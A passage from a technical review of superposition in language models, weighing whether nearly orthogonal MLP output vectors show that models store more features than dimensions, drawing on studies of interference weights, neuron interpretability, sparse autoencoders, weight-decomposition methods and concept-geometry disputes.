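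They also proved that no linear readout can do much better. For a fixed error, the required width is at least proportional to (k²/log k) × log(m/k). Adding a constant and an activation function such as ReLU doesn't change this for features that are either on or off. A threshold can remove small errors, but it can't correct a combination in which an inactive feature has a higher reading than an active one. Methods that search for a sparse combination of features matching the whole vector need a width proportional only to k log(m/k), but a single neuron can't do that search.

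The requirement for typical combinations is much weaker. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, considers a fixed set of k active features and random directions. Leaving out other noise, every reading has an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

The necessary width now grows in proportion to k instead of roughly k². For 100,000 features at a width of 4,096 and a maximum error of 0.5, this formula allows 30 active features with a 99% chance of success. The normal approximation gives about 36. If every combination must work, random directions under the ε/k condition allow only about five.

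The two results are compatible because a model with a good set of directions could read all but a small fraction of the combinations of 30 features correctly. Vompa simulated up to 4,096 features in 64 to 512 dimensions, with 40,000 trials per setting. The normal approximation became accurate as failures became rare, which supports using it for the table above.

In real text, the active features are not a random selection. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and may have similar directions. Their overlap can help a model read the usual combination, but it could cause errors with an unusual one such as "Christmas in July". The guarantee assumes that which features are active does not depend on their directions. Vompa also says it is still unknown how much language models rely on linear readouts of this kind.

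An experiment in the same paper gives mixed evidence on whether real models need more than a linear readout. Vompa replaced the activations in one layer of Qwen3-4B with reconstructions from sparse autoencoders, each limited to 32 active features. An autoencoder that chose its features in a single step raised the model's loss by 0.100. One that chose them one at a time, subtracting each before looking for the next, raised it by 0.041. But another step-by-step method raised it by 0.098 to 0.132, little or no improvement on the single-step version.

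### Reading directions can differ from writing directions

So far, the layer has read each feature with the same vector that represents it, but Garg and colleagues point out that this isn't necessary. For example, two features with directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.8. Reading the first with (1, −4/3) and the second with (0, 5/3) still recovers both exactly, because each reading vector is perpendicular to the other feature's direction.

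The same method works for large sets of features. Garg and colleagues constructed examples by adding one large shared vector to every vector in a nearly orthogonal set. The resulting feature directions are all almost parallel, yet a linear readout that is unaffected by the shared vector recovers every sparse combination.

For MLP neurons, interference therefore depends on the overlap between one neuron's output vector and the input weight vectors of later neurons that read something else. The cosine between two output vectors measures this only indirectly, though it is a better guide when the reading vectors are short. In the two-feature example, both reading vectors have length 5/3, so they amplify any other noise in their direction. Garg and colleagues proved that if all writing and reading vectors have lengths close to 1 and the errors are small, different features must have nearly orthogonal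 directions.

### Computing is harder than storing

A model also has to compute its features, which takes more dimensions than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Adler and Shavit about networks that compute the logical AND of many pairs of features, using a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight. If one architecture must be able to compute any list of such ANDs, the length of the list can grow no faster than roughly the square of the network's width. The number of sparse features the network can store grows exponentially with width.

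Training doesn't necessarily find the solutions that are possible in theory. In an experiment covered by the same survey, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained networks with 50 neurons to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse inputs. Networks trained on the squared error handled half of the inputs and ignored the rest. When they instead used the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, the networks spread each input over five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. These networks shared neurons rather than residual stream dimensions, but the results show that sparsity alone doesn't determine whether training leads to superposition.

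### Interference weights

Overlaps also create unwanted connections. If one component writes to the residual stream along a vector w and another reads along a vector r, the direct connection between them has strength r · w, which researchers call a virtual weight. Two unrelated components have a nonzero virtual weight if their vectors happen to overlap. Researchers at Anthropic call such weights interference weights if they have no use or make the model's predictions worse.

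Olah and colleagues studied interference weights in a toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions, in which each feature was active 2% of the time. The model has 10,000 virtual weights from input features to outputs, but its task needs only the 100 that connect each feature to itself; the rest are interference weights. The researchers trained two copies from different random seeds and stopped before training had finished. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other.

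Comparing copies in this way can help separate learned connections from accidental ones if researchers can match the features of the two models. A weight's size alone is a less reliable guide, because many interference weights were as large as useful ones in a more complicated toy model with 128 features and 16 dimensions. Olah and colleagues describe all these results as very preliminary.

A follow-up study, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer with a width of 256 and about 2.9 million parameters, trained on text and code. The researchers replaced the MLP with a transcoder, a network of 4,096 sparse features trained to reproduce the MLP's output, because its features are easier to interpret than neurons. They then multiplied the weight matrices to get about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions,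 features and next-token scores.

They used two measures of a virtual weight. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much the output probabilities would change without it. Its helpfulness is how much the loss would rise without it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. Helpfulness takes a lot of compute to measure, so they measured it only for samples.

The connection from "IN" to "utions", the example from the first section, was harmful, but about a thousand times less effective than the most effective connections from the same token. Other parts of the model usually gave "utions" such a low score that the connection hardly changed its probability. Competition between tokens for probability therefore keeps much of the interference from affecting the result, which is part of what the ReLU does in the toy models.

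Most virtual weights had little effect. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07, compared with a total loss of about 3.3 at the end of training. The most effective weights were nearly always helpful. In each group of connections, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one in the sample.

Removing interference did not leave the small set of meaningful connections the researchers had hoped for. About 48% of a random sample of weights were helpful on average, though often only slightly. Keeping 1% of the virtual weights, roughly as many as the original model has parameters, made the predictions much worse.

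Some of the harmful weights may also come from too little training rather than a shortage of dimensions. The model trained on only about 98 million tokens, and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have removed some of them. The model is also only 256 dimensions wide. Random directions at that width typically overlap by 0.06, four times as much as at a width of 4,096, so a single accidental connection should be weaker in a larger model. But a larger model probably has many more features active at once, and total interference depends on both the number of active features and the size of their overlaps.

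## Is each neuron's output vector a feature?

Most neurons' output vectors are probably not individual features. Some promote an easily recognizable set of tokens, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and many features seem to involve several neurons. This weakens the argument from near-orthogonality to superposition, because the angles between output vectors are angles between features only if each vector represents a separate feature.

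### Key-value memories

Geva and colleagues made the best-known argument for treating output vectors as features. They proposed in 2020 that an MLP layer works like a key-value memory. Each neuron's input weight vector is a key that detects a pattern in the text so far, and its output vector is a value that promotes tokens that tend to follow that pattern.

There is fairly good evidence that keys respond to recognizable patterns. Annotators found at least one pattern for every neuron they examined, and 65% to 80% of the texts that activated the neurons most strongly fit a pattern. One neuron responded to texts about television shows, and another to texts that ended partway through a time range, such as "from 11:00 am to".

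The evidence about values is weaker. The researchers multiplied each value by the unembedding and checked whether its top token was the next token in the text that most activated the neuron. This almost never happened in the first ten of the model's 16 layers, and the rate rose to only 3.5% in the later ones. Random guessing would succeed 0.0004% of the time, so keys and values are clearly related in the later layers. The test was strict, since a value can promote many plausible tokens without ranking the right one first.

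But a layer's effect often comes from many neurons together. In every layer, for at least about 68% of texts, the token that the layer as a whole promoted most was not the top token of any single output vector.

Geva and colleagues (2022) used this reading of output vectors to reduce the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost 50%. Some output vectors therefore have a meaning clear enough to guide changes to the model's text.

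Reading output vectors as lists of tokens makes the most sense near the end of a model. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained 12-layer models the size of the smallest GPT-2 and compared the token scores that each MLP layer's output would produce with the model's final scores. The angle between the two sets of scores was about 85 degrees through most of the network and fell to about 55 degrees over the last four layers. The early output vectors may mainly carry information for later layers to use. They could still be meaningful as lists of tokens, since a layer can promote tokens other than the final answer.

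### Neurons with a recognizable job

Gurnee and colleagues found that many output vectors in the later layers of GPT-2 models have a clear effect on the next token. Prediction neurons make a coherent set of tokens more likely, such as the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. Suppression neurons make a coherent set less likely, such as tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. Partition neurons divide the vocabulary into two groups, such as tokens that begin with a space and tokens that don't.

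Prediction neurons became more common from about halfway through the models, and suppression neurons outnumbered them at the very end. The researchers found much the same pattern in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

Other neurons have a clear function but are harder to describe as representing a feature. One neuron in layer 4 of GPT-2 medium makes an attention head in the next layer focus on the marker at the beginning of the text, which practically switches the head off. Nearly all neurons that are active on a very large share of tokens have output vectors that point almost opposite to their input weight vectors. When such a neuron is active, it partly erases the signal that activated it, so its output vector reuses an existing direction.

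In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the strongest recent case for neurons as units. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on this choice, kept the top ones and fixed the rest at their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. Achieving the same result took about as many SAE features, but about 100 times as many coordinates of the MLP's output.

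That last difference probably arises because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, whereas nothing comparable ties the MLP's output to particular coordinates. However, the coordinates of a model's internal state are slightly special. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, matched individual coordinates between pairs of models and found an average correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.25 after a random rotation.

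The verb experiment shows that a small set of neurons can carry out a task, but not that each of them represents one feature. A neuron that matters for verb agreement may also have unrelated functions in other texts.

### Several features per neuron, several neurons per feature

Under the strict definition in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a polysemantic neuron must be strongly active for two distinct concepts, and changing its activation must affect the model's behaviour for both. A list of the texts that activate a neuron can make polysemanticity likely, but it can't establish the effect on behaviour. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) divided each neuron's activations into groups with different meanings. The resulting descriptions matched the activations better than those from simpler methods.

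*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) treated every neuron as a feature and ran the same tests on neurons as on SAE features. In one test, a language model described a feature and then used the description to predict when the feature would be active. In a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, neurons scored 0.71 and SAE features scored 0.78. But neurons in an untrained model scored 0.68, so this test provides little evidence about whether training gave neurons a clear meaning.

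One of the researchers also examined 50 randomly chosen neurons and 50 SAE features, and could not interpret 36 of the neurons and 35 of the features. The two methods therefore had similar results partly because both did poorly.

They then compared the output vectors with the directions learned by a transcoder for the same layer. Only 5.7% of the 9,216 output vectors had a cosine above 0.9 with any of the transcoder's 16,384 directions, and 41% had no cosine above 0.3. A cosine of 0.3 is well above chance, since the closest of 16,384 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.08 with an output vector at this model's width. So output vectors and transcoder directions are often related but rarely the same. Either set could be the one that matches the model's features less well.

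Neurons also differ between copies of a model. Gurnee and colleagues compared five separately trained copies of each GPT-2 model on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in each other copy whose activations correlated most with its own, and averaged these correlations. They subtracted the corresponding average for random mixtures of neurons, and called a neuron universal if the difference was above 0.5.

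By this measure, about 1.3% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium were universal (1,253 of 98,304), compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 small and 1.3% in Pythia-160M. The universal neurons were usually inactive but sometimes very active, as expected of neurons that each detect one rare feature. For example, 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet had universal neurons that responded to them.

The threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary. A neuron that doesn't recur can still represent a feature, because another copy of the model might represent that feature with a combination of neurons or might not have learned it. Even so, if each feature normally had its own neuron, and copies of a model learned mostly the same features, far more neurons should recur.

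Sometimes several neurons also write the same feature. GPT-2 medium has many prediction and suppression neurons for the same kinds of token, including years. Surprisingly, the suppression neurons for years are more active when the next token is a year. This fits the researchers' explanation that apparent duplicates are neurons making imperfect estimates of the same thing. Here, some neurons raise the probability of a year and others correct it downwards. The feature's output direction would then be a weighted sum of many output vectors.

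### Perpendicular neurons can have overlapping features

When features share neurons, the angles between output vectors no longer determine the angles between features. Suppose three neurons have perpendicular output vectors w₁, w₂ and w₃, each of length one. Feature A activates the first two neurons equally, and feature B the last two:

| Feature | Activations | What the layer writes |
|---|---|---|
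| A | (1, 1, 0) | w₁ + w₂ |
| B | (0, 1, 1) | w₂ + w₃ |

The dot product of the two sums is w₂ · w₂ = 1, because all the other products are zero. Each sum has length √2, so the cosine between the features' directions is 1/(√2 × √2) = 0.5. The features' directions are therefore only 60 degrees apart, even though the output vectors are orthogonal.

Features can also be written in perpendicular directions when the neurons' output vectors are not perpendicular. Suppose two neurons have output vectors w₁ and w₂ of length one, with a cosine of 0.6. If one feature produces the activations (1, 1) and another produces (1, −1), the layer writes w₁ + w₂ for the first and w₁ − w₂ for the second, which are exactly perpendicular. The second feature requires a negative activation, which gated neurons can have.

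In general, if two features produce the lists of activations p and q, the dot product of what the layer writes for them is

pᵀ G q

where G is the neuron-by-neuron Gram matrix of the output vectors. If the output vectors are perpendicular and have length one, G is the identity matrix, and the cosine between the features' directions is the same as the cosine between p and q. If the output vectors are random instead, the two cosines typically differ by at most about 1/√d.

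When output vectors are nearly orthogonal, the directions of two features therefore overlap about as much as their activation patterns do. If two features each use ten neurons equally and share two of them, the cosine between their directions is about 0.2, more than five times the typical overlap of random vectors in 768 dimensions.

The number of neurons doesn't determine the number of features either. The 3,072 neurons in a GPT-2 layer form 4.7 million pairs, so if pairs can represent features, there could be many more features than neurons. There could also be fewer features than neurons. If each feature used its own group of four neurons, the layer would have only 768 features. The four output vectors in each group could be perpendicular to one another and nearly perpendicular to all the others, while the 768 group sums were exactly perpendicular to one another. The layer would then have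 3,072 nearly orthogonal output vectors but no more features than dimensions.

### How much do learned feature directions overlap?

If output vectors are not features, measuring the angles between the features themselves would be better. Researchers don't know a model's true features, so they usually use the directions an SAE has learned.

One public replication of an SAE was trained on the activations of an MLP layer with about 2,000 neurons. The cosines between features active on more than one token in 10,000 had a mean of 0.0026 and a variance of 0.002. Random directions in that space would have a variance of 0.0005, so the typical overlap between these frequent features was about twice what chance would give. The difference remained after removing features that depended on only a few neurons.

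These directions are patterns of activation across neurons, like p and q above, so the layer would pass their overlaps on to the residual stream. A few closely related pairs could account for the excess. If 0.45% of the pairs had a cosine of about 0.58 and the rest were random, both the mean and the variance would match.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found a similar pattern in hundreds of SAEs. The features that contributed most to the total activation were harder to interpret and more often had a near-duplicate direction. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active features, out of thousands, accounted for 7.8% of the activation.

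The overlaps also depend on the SAE. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares the directions of 22 related features, each for a one- or two-letter prefix beginning with "a". The median cosine between these directions was 0.144 in an SAE with 32,768 features and 0.008 in one with 131,072. The larger SAE also allowed twice as many features to be active at once, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

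*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that, in toy models with known features, an SAE's learned directions overlapped least when it had the correct number of active features. With too many or too few, the SAE mixed several true features into one direction. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that close to 60% of the features an SAE learns may depend on its random starting weights. Overlap between SAE directions is therefore only a rough guide to overlap between a model's features.

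*Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that even an accurate cosine would not show whether two features are active on the same tokens.

### ROTATE: splitting a neuron into parts

Two methods from 2026 look for smaller units in the weights. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduced ROTATE, which splits one neuron's weight vector into directions that each affect a related group of tokens. It needs the model's weights but no text.

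ROTATE relies on kurtosis, a measure of how much a few extreme values dominate a distribution. A vector that strongly promotes a few tokens and barely affects the rest has token scores with high kurtosis. The median kurtosis of neurons already known to represent a single concept was higher than that of 90% of randomly chosen neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B.

For a weight vector w, the method works as follows:

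1. Start from a random reflection of w, which gives a vector v of the same length.
2. Adjust v to increase the kurtosis of its token scores, with a penalty for moving away from the direction of w.
3. Save v as a "vocabulary channel" and exclude the tokens with the most extreme scores from later rounds.
4. Repeat until there are 50 channels.

The researchers applied this to 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. To test each channel, they had a language model describe it and write texts that matched the description. A channel passed if these texts activated the neuron more than neutral texts did. The channels' average scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.71, compared with 0.33 to 0.49 for SAE features similar to the neuron's weights and 0.17 to 0.25 for a random baseline.

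The researchers also removed single channels from the vector that controls a neuron's gate. The neuron's activation fell to nearly zero on texts that matched the removed channel and hardly changed on others. This is good evidence that the neurons respond to several separate things, because they were chosen at random rather than for being polysemantic.

Removing a channel from an output vector had a similarly specific effect. When the researchers had the model itself decode the vector into words, the channel's own tokens appeared 87% to 90% less often. Removing a different channel made them appear 14% to 24% more often on average, though with large variation.

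However, this doesn't make output channels separate features. Different texts can activate a neuron through different input channels, but the neuron always adds its whole output vector, so its output channels always appear together in the same proportions. The model can write one of them alone only if other neurons cancel the rest.

### VPD: splitting the weight matrices

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split whole weight matrices instead of single neurons. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes a matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

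W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece reads its input along one direction, v, and writes along another, u. The output projection W_out is already a sum of such pieces, one per neuron, each of which reads the neuron's activation and writes along its output vector. VPD can split W_out into other pieces, which may read from many neurons. The write directions of these pieces are the counterparts of the neurons' output vectors.

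A matrix has infinitely many such decompositions, so VPD needs a way to choose among them. A second network estimates which pieces the model needs at each token position, and training keeps their number small. The model must also give nearly the same output when the other pieces are weakened or removed in any combination, including combinations chosen to change the output as much as possible.

The researchers applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, a width of 768 and 3,072 neurons per MLP layer. They allowed 38,912 pieces across 24 attention and MLP matrices, but the model used only 9,972 of them, with an average of 205 at each position. In separate runs with half to four times as many pieces available, the number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, the number of features in transcoders grew almost in proportion to the number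 available.

These counts suggest that a layer can have far more neurons than separate things it writes. Layer 1, the second of the four, used 848 pieces, with 386 in the attention matrices and 462 in the MLP's input and output matrices together. By this count, the layer's 3,072 output vectors provide fewer than 462 separate write directions, also fewer than the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. Layers 0 and 3 each used over 3,400 pieces, so the same may not be true of them.

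The decomposition is not exact. The model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84 when the researchers randomly weakened the pieces it supposedly didn't need, and to 2.94 when they removed them all. Moderately damaging combinations of weakened pieces changed the predictions noticeably, and the combinations found by a longer search for harmful ones made the predictions useless.

Still, some write directions behave much like features. One piece of an MLP output matrix was active mainly on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". The researchers replaced its write direction with one that promotes the letter "o", and the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. But they picked this case because it looked easy, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

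VPD also gives a reason for caution about small circuits. Using only six pieces, the model predicted "her" in "The princess lost her crown" with a probability of 0.895, higher than the original 0.586. But when the researchers chose the most harmful settings for the remaining pieces, the probability fell below 0.0005. A circuit trained to withstand such settings had 150 pieces. Arora and colleagues used a much milder test, fixing the neurons outside their circuits at average values, so their 200 neurons may also leave out much of the computation.

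Neurons remain important even if VPD's pieces are better units for describing the weights. The pieces of an MLP's input matrix affect those of its output matrix only through the neurons' activation functions, where several pieces can combine nonlinearly. Bushnaq and colleagues have only preliminary results on how the pieces combine.

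## Does near-orthogonality show that a model uses superposition?

Near-orthogonality is very weak evidence of superposition. Models that use superposition probably have nearly orthogonal output vectors, but so do models with random weights, and trained models that store few features could too. Evidence about what later layers do with the output vectors is stronger, but it covers only a small number of neurons.

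### The argument in three premises

The argument from near-orthogonality to superposition goes like this:

1. An MLP layer has more output vectors than the residual stream has dimensions.
2. In trained models, these vectors are nearly orthogonal.
3. Nearly orthogonal output vectors represent different features.

If all three premises are true, the layer writes more features than there are dimensions, which is bottleneck superposition.

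The first premise is true of any layer with n greater than d, because W_out has n columns whatever numbers it contains. The second is true on average, although the average would also be low in a layer with four exact copies of each direction. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is doubtful because neurons and features don't match one to one.

Nearly orthogonal vectors can even represent the same concept. Gerstner and Schütze call this "double checking" when it happens inside a gated neuron, whose gate vector and linear input vector are usually close to perpendicular. One neuron in OLMo-7B promotes "well" when both vectors detect that "well" is already a likely next token, for example after "Oh". Two perpendicular vectors can both be similar to a third vector. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). The gate and linear input vectors are both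 input vectors, but two output vectors could be related to a third direction in the same way.

The third premise might still be roughly true, so it is worth asking how much the observation should change anyone's mind. Bayes' rule gives the answer in terms of odds:

odds after = odds before × P(near-orthogonal, given superposition) / P(near-orthogonal, given no superposition)

Suppose, for illustration, that output vectors are nearly orthogonal in 99% of models with superposition and 90% of models without it. Near-orthogonality would then be only 1.1 times as likely in a model with superposition, so observing it would raise the probability that a model uses superposition from 50% to only 52%. For it to be ten times as likely, near-orthogonality would have to be rare in models without superposition.

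Near-orthogonality is probably also common in models that don't use superposition. For example, a layer of width 1,024 might learn something that needs only 100 dimensions. Each output vector would then be the sum of a learned part in those 100 dimensions and random values left over from before training. If the learned part makes up a seventh of each vector's squared length, the mean absolute cosine is about 0.027. Hu and colleagues measured the same value in a trained model of this width, compared with 0.025 for random vectors. Even if the learned part makes up half of the squared length, the mean is only about 0.045. Many training methods gradually shrink the starting values, so a typical layer may not look like this, but the mean absolute cosine can't rule out that it does.

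Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, mention an even more extreme, real case in which Zhong and Andreas trained only the embeddings of some transformers and left every other weight random. The models still learned to carry out algorithms. These models' output vectors are nearly orthogonal, but the angles between them contain no information about what the models learned.

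### Untrained transformers

Interpretability researchers have had the same problem with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which can split a model's activations into thousands of directions that people can interpret. Many of them took this as a sign of superposition. Heap and colleagues tested whether SAEs can also do this for untrained models.

They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model they used the trained version, the version from before training, and two versions in which they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, one of which kept the trained embeddings. In a fifth version, the control, every occurrence of a token received a new random vector, so nothing in the model's input identified two occurrences as the same token.

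A language model then described 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers tested how well the descriptions predicted where the features were active. The scores for trained and random models were similar in many settings, particularly for the larger models, while the control scored close to chance. At 70 million parameters, the trained model scored more clearly above the random one. In an earlier study of one-layer transformers, Bricken and colleagues also found that these scores separated trained models from random ones.

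In the random models, most features were active on one token or a few, such as "trainers" or "papers". In the trained models, features in later layers were active on more tokens, and some of these features were still easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured this spread as the entropy of a feature's activation across tokens. This entropy rose with depth in trained models but not in random ones, so it reflected learning that the interpretability scores did not.

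One explanation they propose is that random layers pass on superposition that is already present in their input. If x = Dz, where z is a long list of sparse features and D gives each of them a direction, then multiplying by any matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The same sparse features remain, but their directions change. Heap and colleagues found some support for this in toy experiments, but they found that a random MLP can also make dense, unstructured inputs look sparser. They did not determine which effect matters more in transformers.

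Untrained models are hard to use as examples of models without superposition. An untrained model with 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions already gives each token its own direction, so by Nanda's way of counting, it has more features than dimensions. Comparing a trained model with untrained weights can therefore show whether training changed something, but not whether superposition was absent to begin with. To find out how often near-orthogonality occurs without superposition, researchers would need models that have learned fewer features than they have dimensions.

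### Random directions in an SAE

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. In one version, the SAE's directions stayed at their random starting values throughout training. In another, each direction could move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value had to stay at or above 0.8. A third version froze the weights that determine when each feature is active.

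For Gemma-2-2B, these SAEs had 73,728 directions in 2,304 dimensions. The restricted SAEs did almost as well as ordinary ones:

| Test | Restricted SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

A set of nearly orthogonal directions can therefore describe a model's activations well even if the model doesn't use those directions. The result is less striking for the version whose directions could move, because a vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can have a component perpendicular to that value that is 0.6 times its own length. Training can therefore still change the directions substantially.

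SAEs can also fail to find superposition where it exists. The researchers generated artificial activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four SAE designs they tested found only 7% to 9% of the features while explaining 71% of the variance. The fourth design found 43%. An SAE's directions are therefore poor evidence of which features a model has or lacks, even when the SAE performs well.

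### The dispute over orthogonal concepts

A dispute about concept directions shows how hard it can be to choose the right baseline. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) argued that a language model represents related concepts in a particular geometric arrangement. They first whitened the Gemma model's unembedding vectors, that is, stretched and rotated the space until the vocabulary varied equally in all directions. They then estimated a vector for each of 957 concepts from the whitened vectors of the words that belong to that concept.

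They predicted that the vector for a specific concept is its parent concept's vector plus a perpendicular vector. For example, the vector for "mammal" minus the vector for "animal" should be perpendicular to the vector for "animal". Changing "mammal" to "bird" would then leave the "animal" component unchanged.

The critics' first response, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, applied the published code to other sets of words. One set contained emotions, where "joy" and "sadness" should point in roughly opposite directions. Another contained five nonsense categories of about 100 unrelated words each, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". The plots showed much the same orthogonality as for animals. A longer version, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, found this orthogonality even with a random unembedding matrix. The critics attributed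 it to the whitening and the large number of dimensions, since random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular.

High dimension alone gives the wrong prediction for this test, however. If the parent vector p and the child vector c are perpendicular and equally long, then

(c − p) · p = −|p|²

and the cosine between c − p and p is −0.71. For that cosine to be zero, the child must overlap with the parent by exactly the right amount.

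Nonsense categories can produce this overlap because the parent category includes all the child's words. For example, suppose four words have perpendicular vectors of length one, and each concept's vector is the average of its words' vectors. If the parent contains all four words and the child contains two of them, their dot product is 1/4. The parent's squared length is also 1/4, so the difference between the two vectors is perpendicular to the parent. The result is the same whatever the words mean. Park and colleagues used a more elaborate estimate than an average, but it showed the same effect.

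Park and colleagues agreed that their original experiments lacked baselines, and they added several. When they gave each concept a random parent, the cosines were no longer near zero. When they shuffled the words' vectors but kept the category lists, orthogonality remained, which confirmed that shared words could produce it. They then estimated the child and the parent from different samples of words, and orthogonality disappeared for the shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones. This is good evidence that the orthogonality depends on meaning and isn't just a result of the method.

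The critics were still right about the early plots, and their example of emotions remains a problem. Park and colleagues estimated vectors for "joy" and "sadness" directly and found a cosine of 0.22 between them, but a method that captured their opposite meanings should give a negative value.

Even a pattern that passes these controls may have a simpler cause than the one proposed. Words close together in a tree of categories appear near each other in text more often. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) built artificial word vectors from this fact alone, with co-occurrence falling exponentially with distance in the tree. The vectors reproduced the near-zero cosines between children's differences and their parents, which did not appear with random parents.

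The same theory predicts that the strongest directions in a set of word vectors separate broad categories, such as plants from animals, and that weaker directions separate finer ones. Nava and Wyart confirmed this in simple word embeddings and in the unembeddings of Gemma 2B. Their results show that the pattern doesn't require a more specific mechanism, but they haven't excluded one, because they have no theory of how a transformer's training produces the pattern.

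Near-orthogonality between unrelated concepts may have a similar origin. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) derives it from the statistics of the training text. In this theory, the embedding and unembedding directions of one concept must match strongly, while those of unrelated concepts must match weakly. This tends to make the unembeddings of unrelated concepts nearly orthogonal. The argument doesn't require more concepts than dimensions, so the same result could appear in a model with more dimensions than concepts.

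### Superposition without near-orthogonality

Superposition doesn't require near-orthogonality either. The toy models stored some features in opposite directions. Garg and colleagues constructed features that were almost parallel but still readable, and showed that a model can write a feature along one direction and read it along another that is almost perpendicular to the first.

Related features in language models often overlap a good deal. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, studied 28 scales such as kind–cruel, soft–hard and foolish–wise in Gemma 3 models. They defined each scale's direction by averaging the differences between ten pairs of antonyms. The positions of 301 words along these directions correlated with people's ratings of the same words at 0.3 to 0.7.

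Many of the scales overlapped, and three dimensions captured 40% to 55% of the variation across all 28. Lack of space can't explain this, because 28 directions could easily be perpendicular in a model with more than a thousand dimensions. The overlaps resembled those in people's ratings, where soft things also tend to seem kind. When the researchers applied the same whitening as Park and colleagues, the average correlation with people's ratings fell by about 20%, so the overlaps contained useful information.

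Kozlowski and colleagues also tested the model's behaviour by moving a word's embedding along one scale and asking the model to judge the word on the others. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful", for example, also made the model associate it more with "kind". The side effects were proportional to the cosine between the two scales' directions. In a model like this, some interference between features reflects a real association.

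*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports an average cosine of about 0.72 between parent and child concepts, such as "mammal" and "dog", while the difference between them is nearly perpendicular to the parent. So concepts that researchers describe as orthogonal may themselves overlap strongly. Examples shared by parent and child could produce similar figures, as in the four-word case, where the cosine between parent and child is 0.71.

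Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* argues more broadly that superposition isn't the whole explanation. If it were, then apart from correlations between features, it shouldn't matter where each feature points as long as the directions are nearly orthogonal. But the days of the week lie on a circle in order, and related features cluster together in maps of SAE features. A copy of the model's activation space with the same features in random positions would lose this information.

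That is a convincing argument against treating near-orthogonality as a full description of a model's features, but a weaker one against superposition itself, since a model could arrange some features by meaning and still have more features than dimensions. The arrangement also doesn't have to reflect a special computation. Nava and Wyart cite related work that derives circles of months from word co-occurrence.

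### Other causes of polysemantic neurons

People often combine near-orthogonality with the observation that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Together, these are less convincing evidence of superposition than they may seem, because polysemantic neurons also have other explanations.

A layer may have fewer features than neurons and still represent them along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. Activation functions act on each neuron separately, which favours one feature per neuron, but only weakly when features are sparse and rarely interfere. A neuron can also be polysemantic by accident. Heap and colleagues point out that single neurons may respond to several concepts even in an untrained network, and Lecomte and colleagues argue that trained neurons can become polysemantic for incidental reasons.

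Some neurons may represent one concept that people don't recognize. A neuron that tracked the entropy of a physical system would respond both to heating and to the mixing of two gases, which someone who didn't know thermodynamics might call unrelated. Finally, a model might store some information as a dense code, in which only whole combinations of activations have meaning, so the idea of one direction per feature would not apply.

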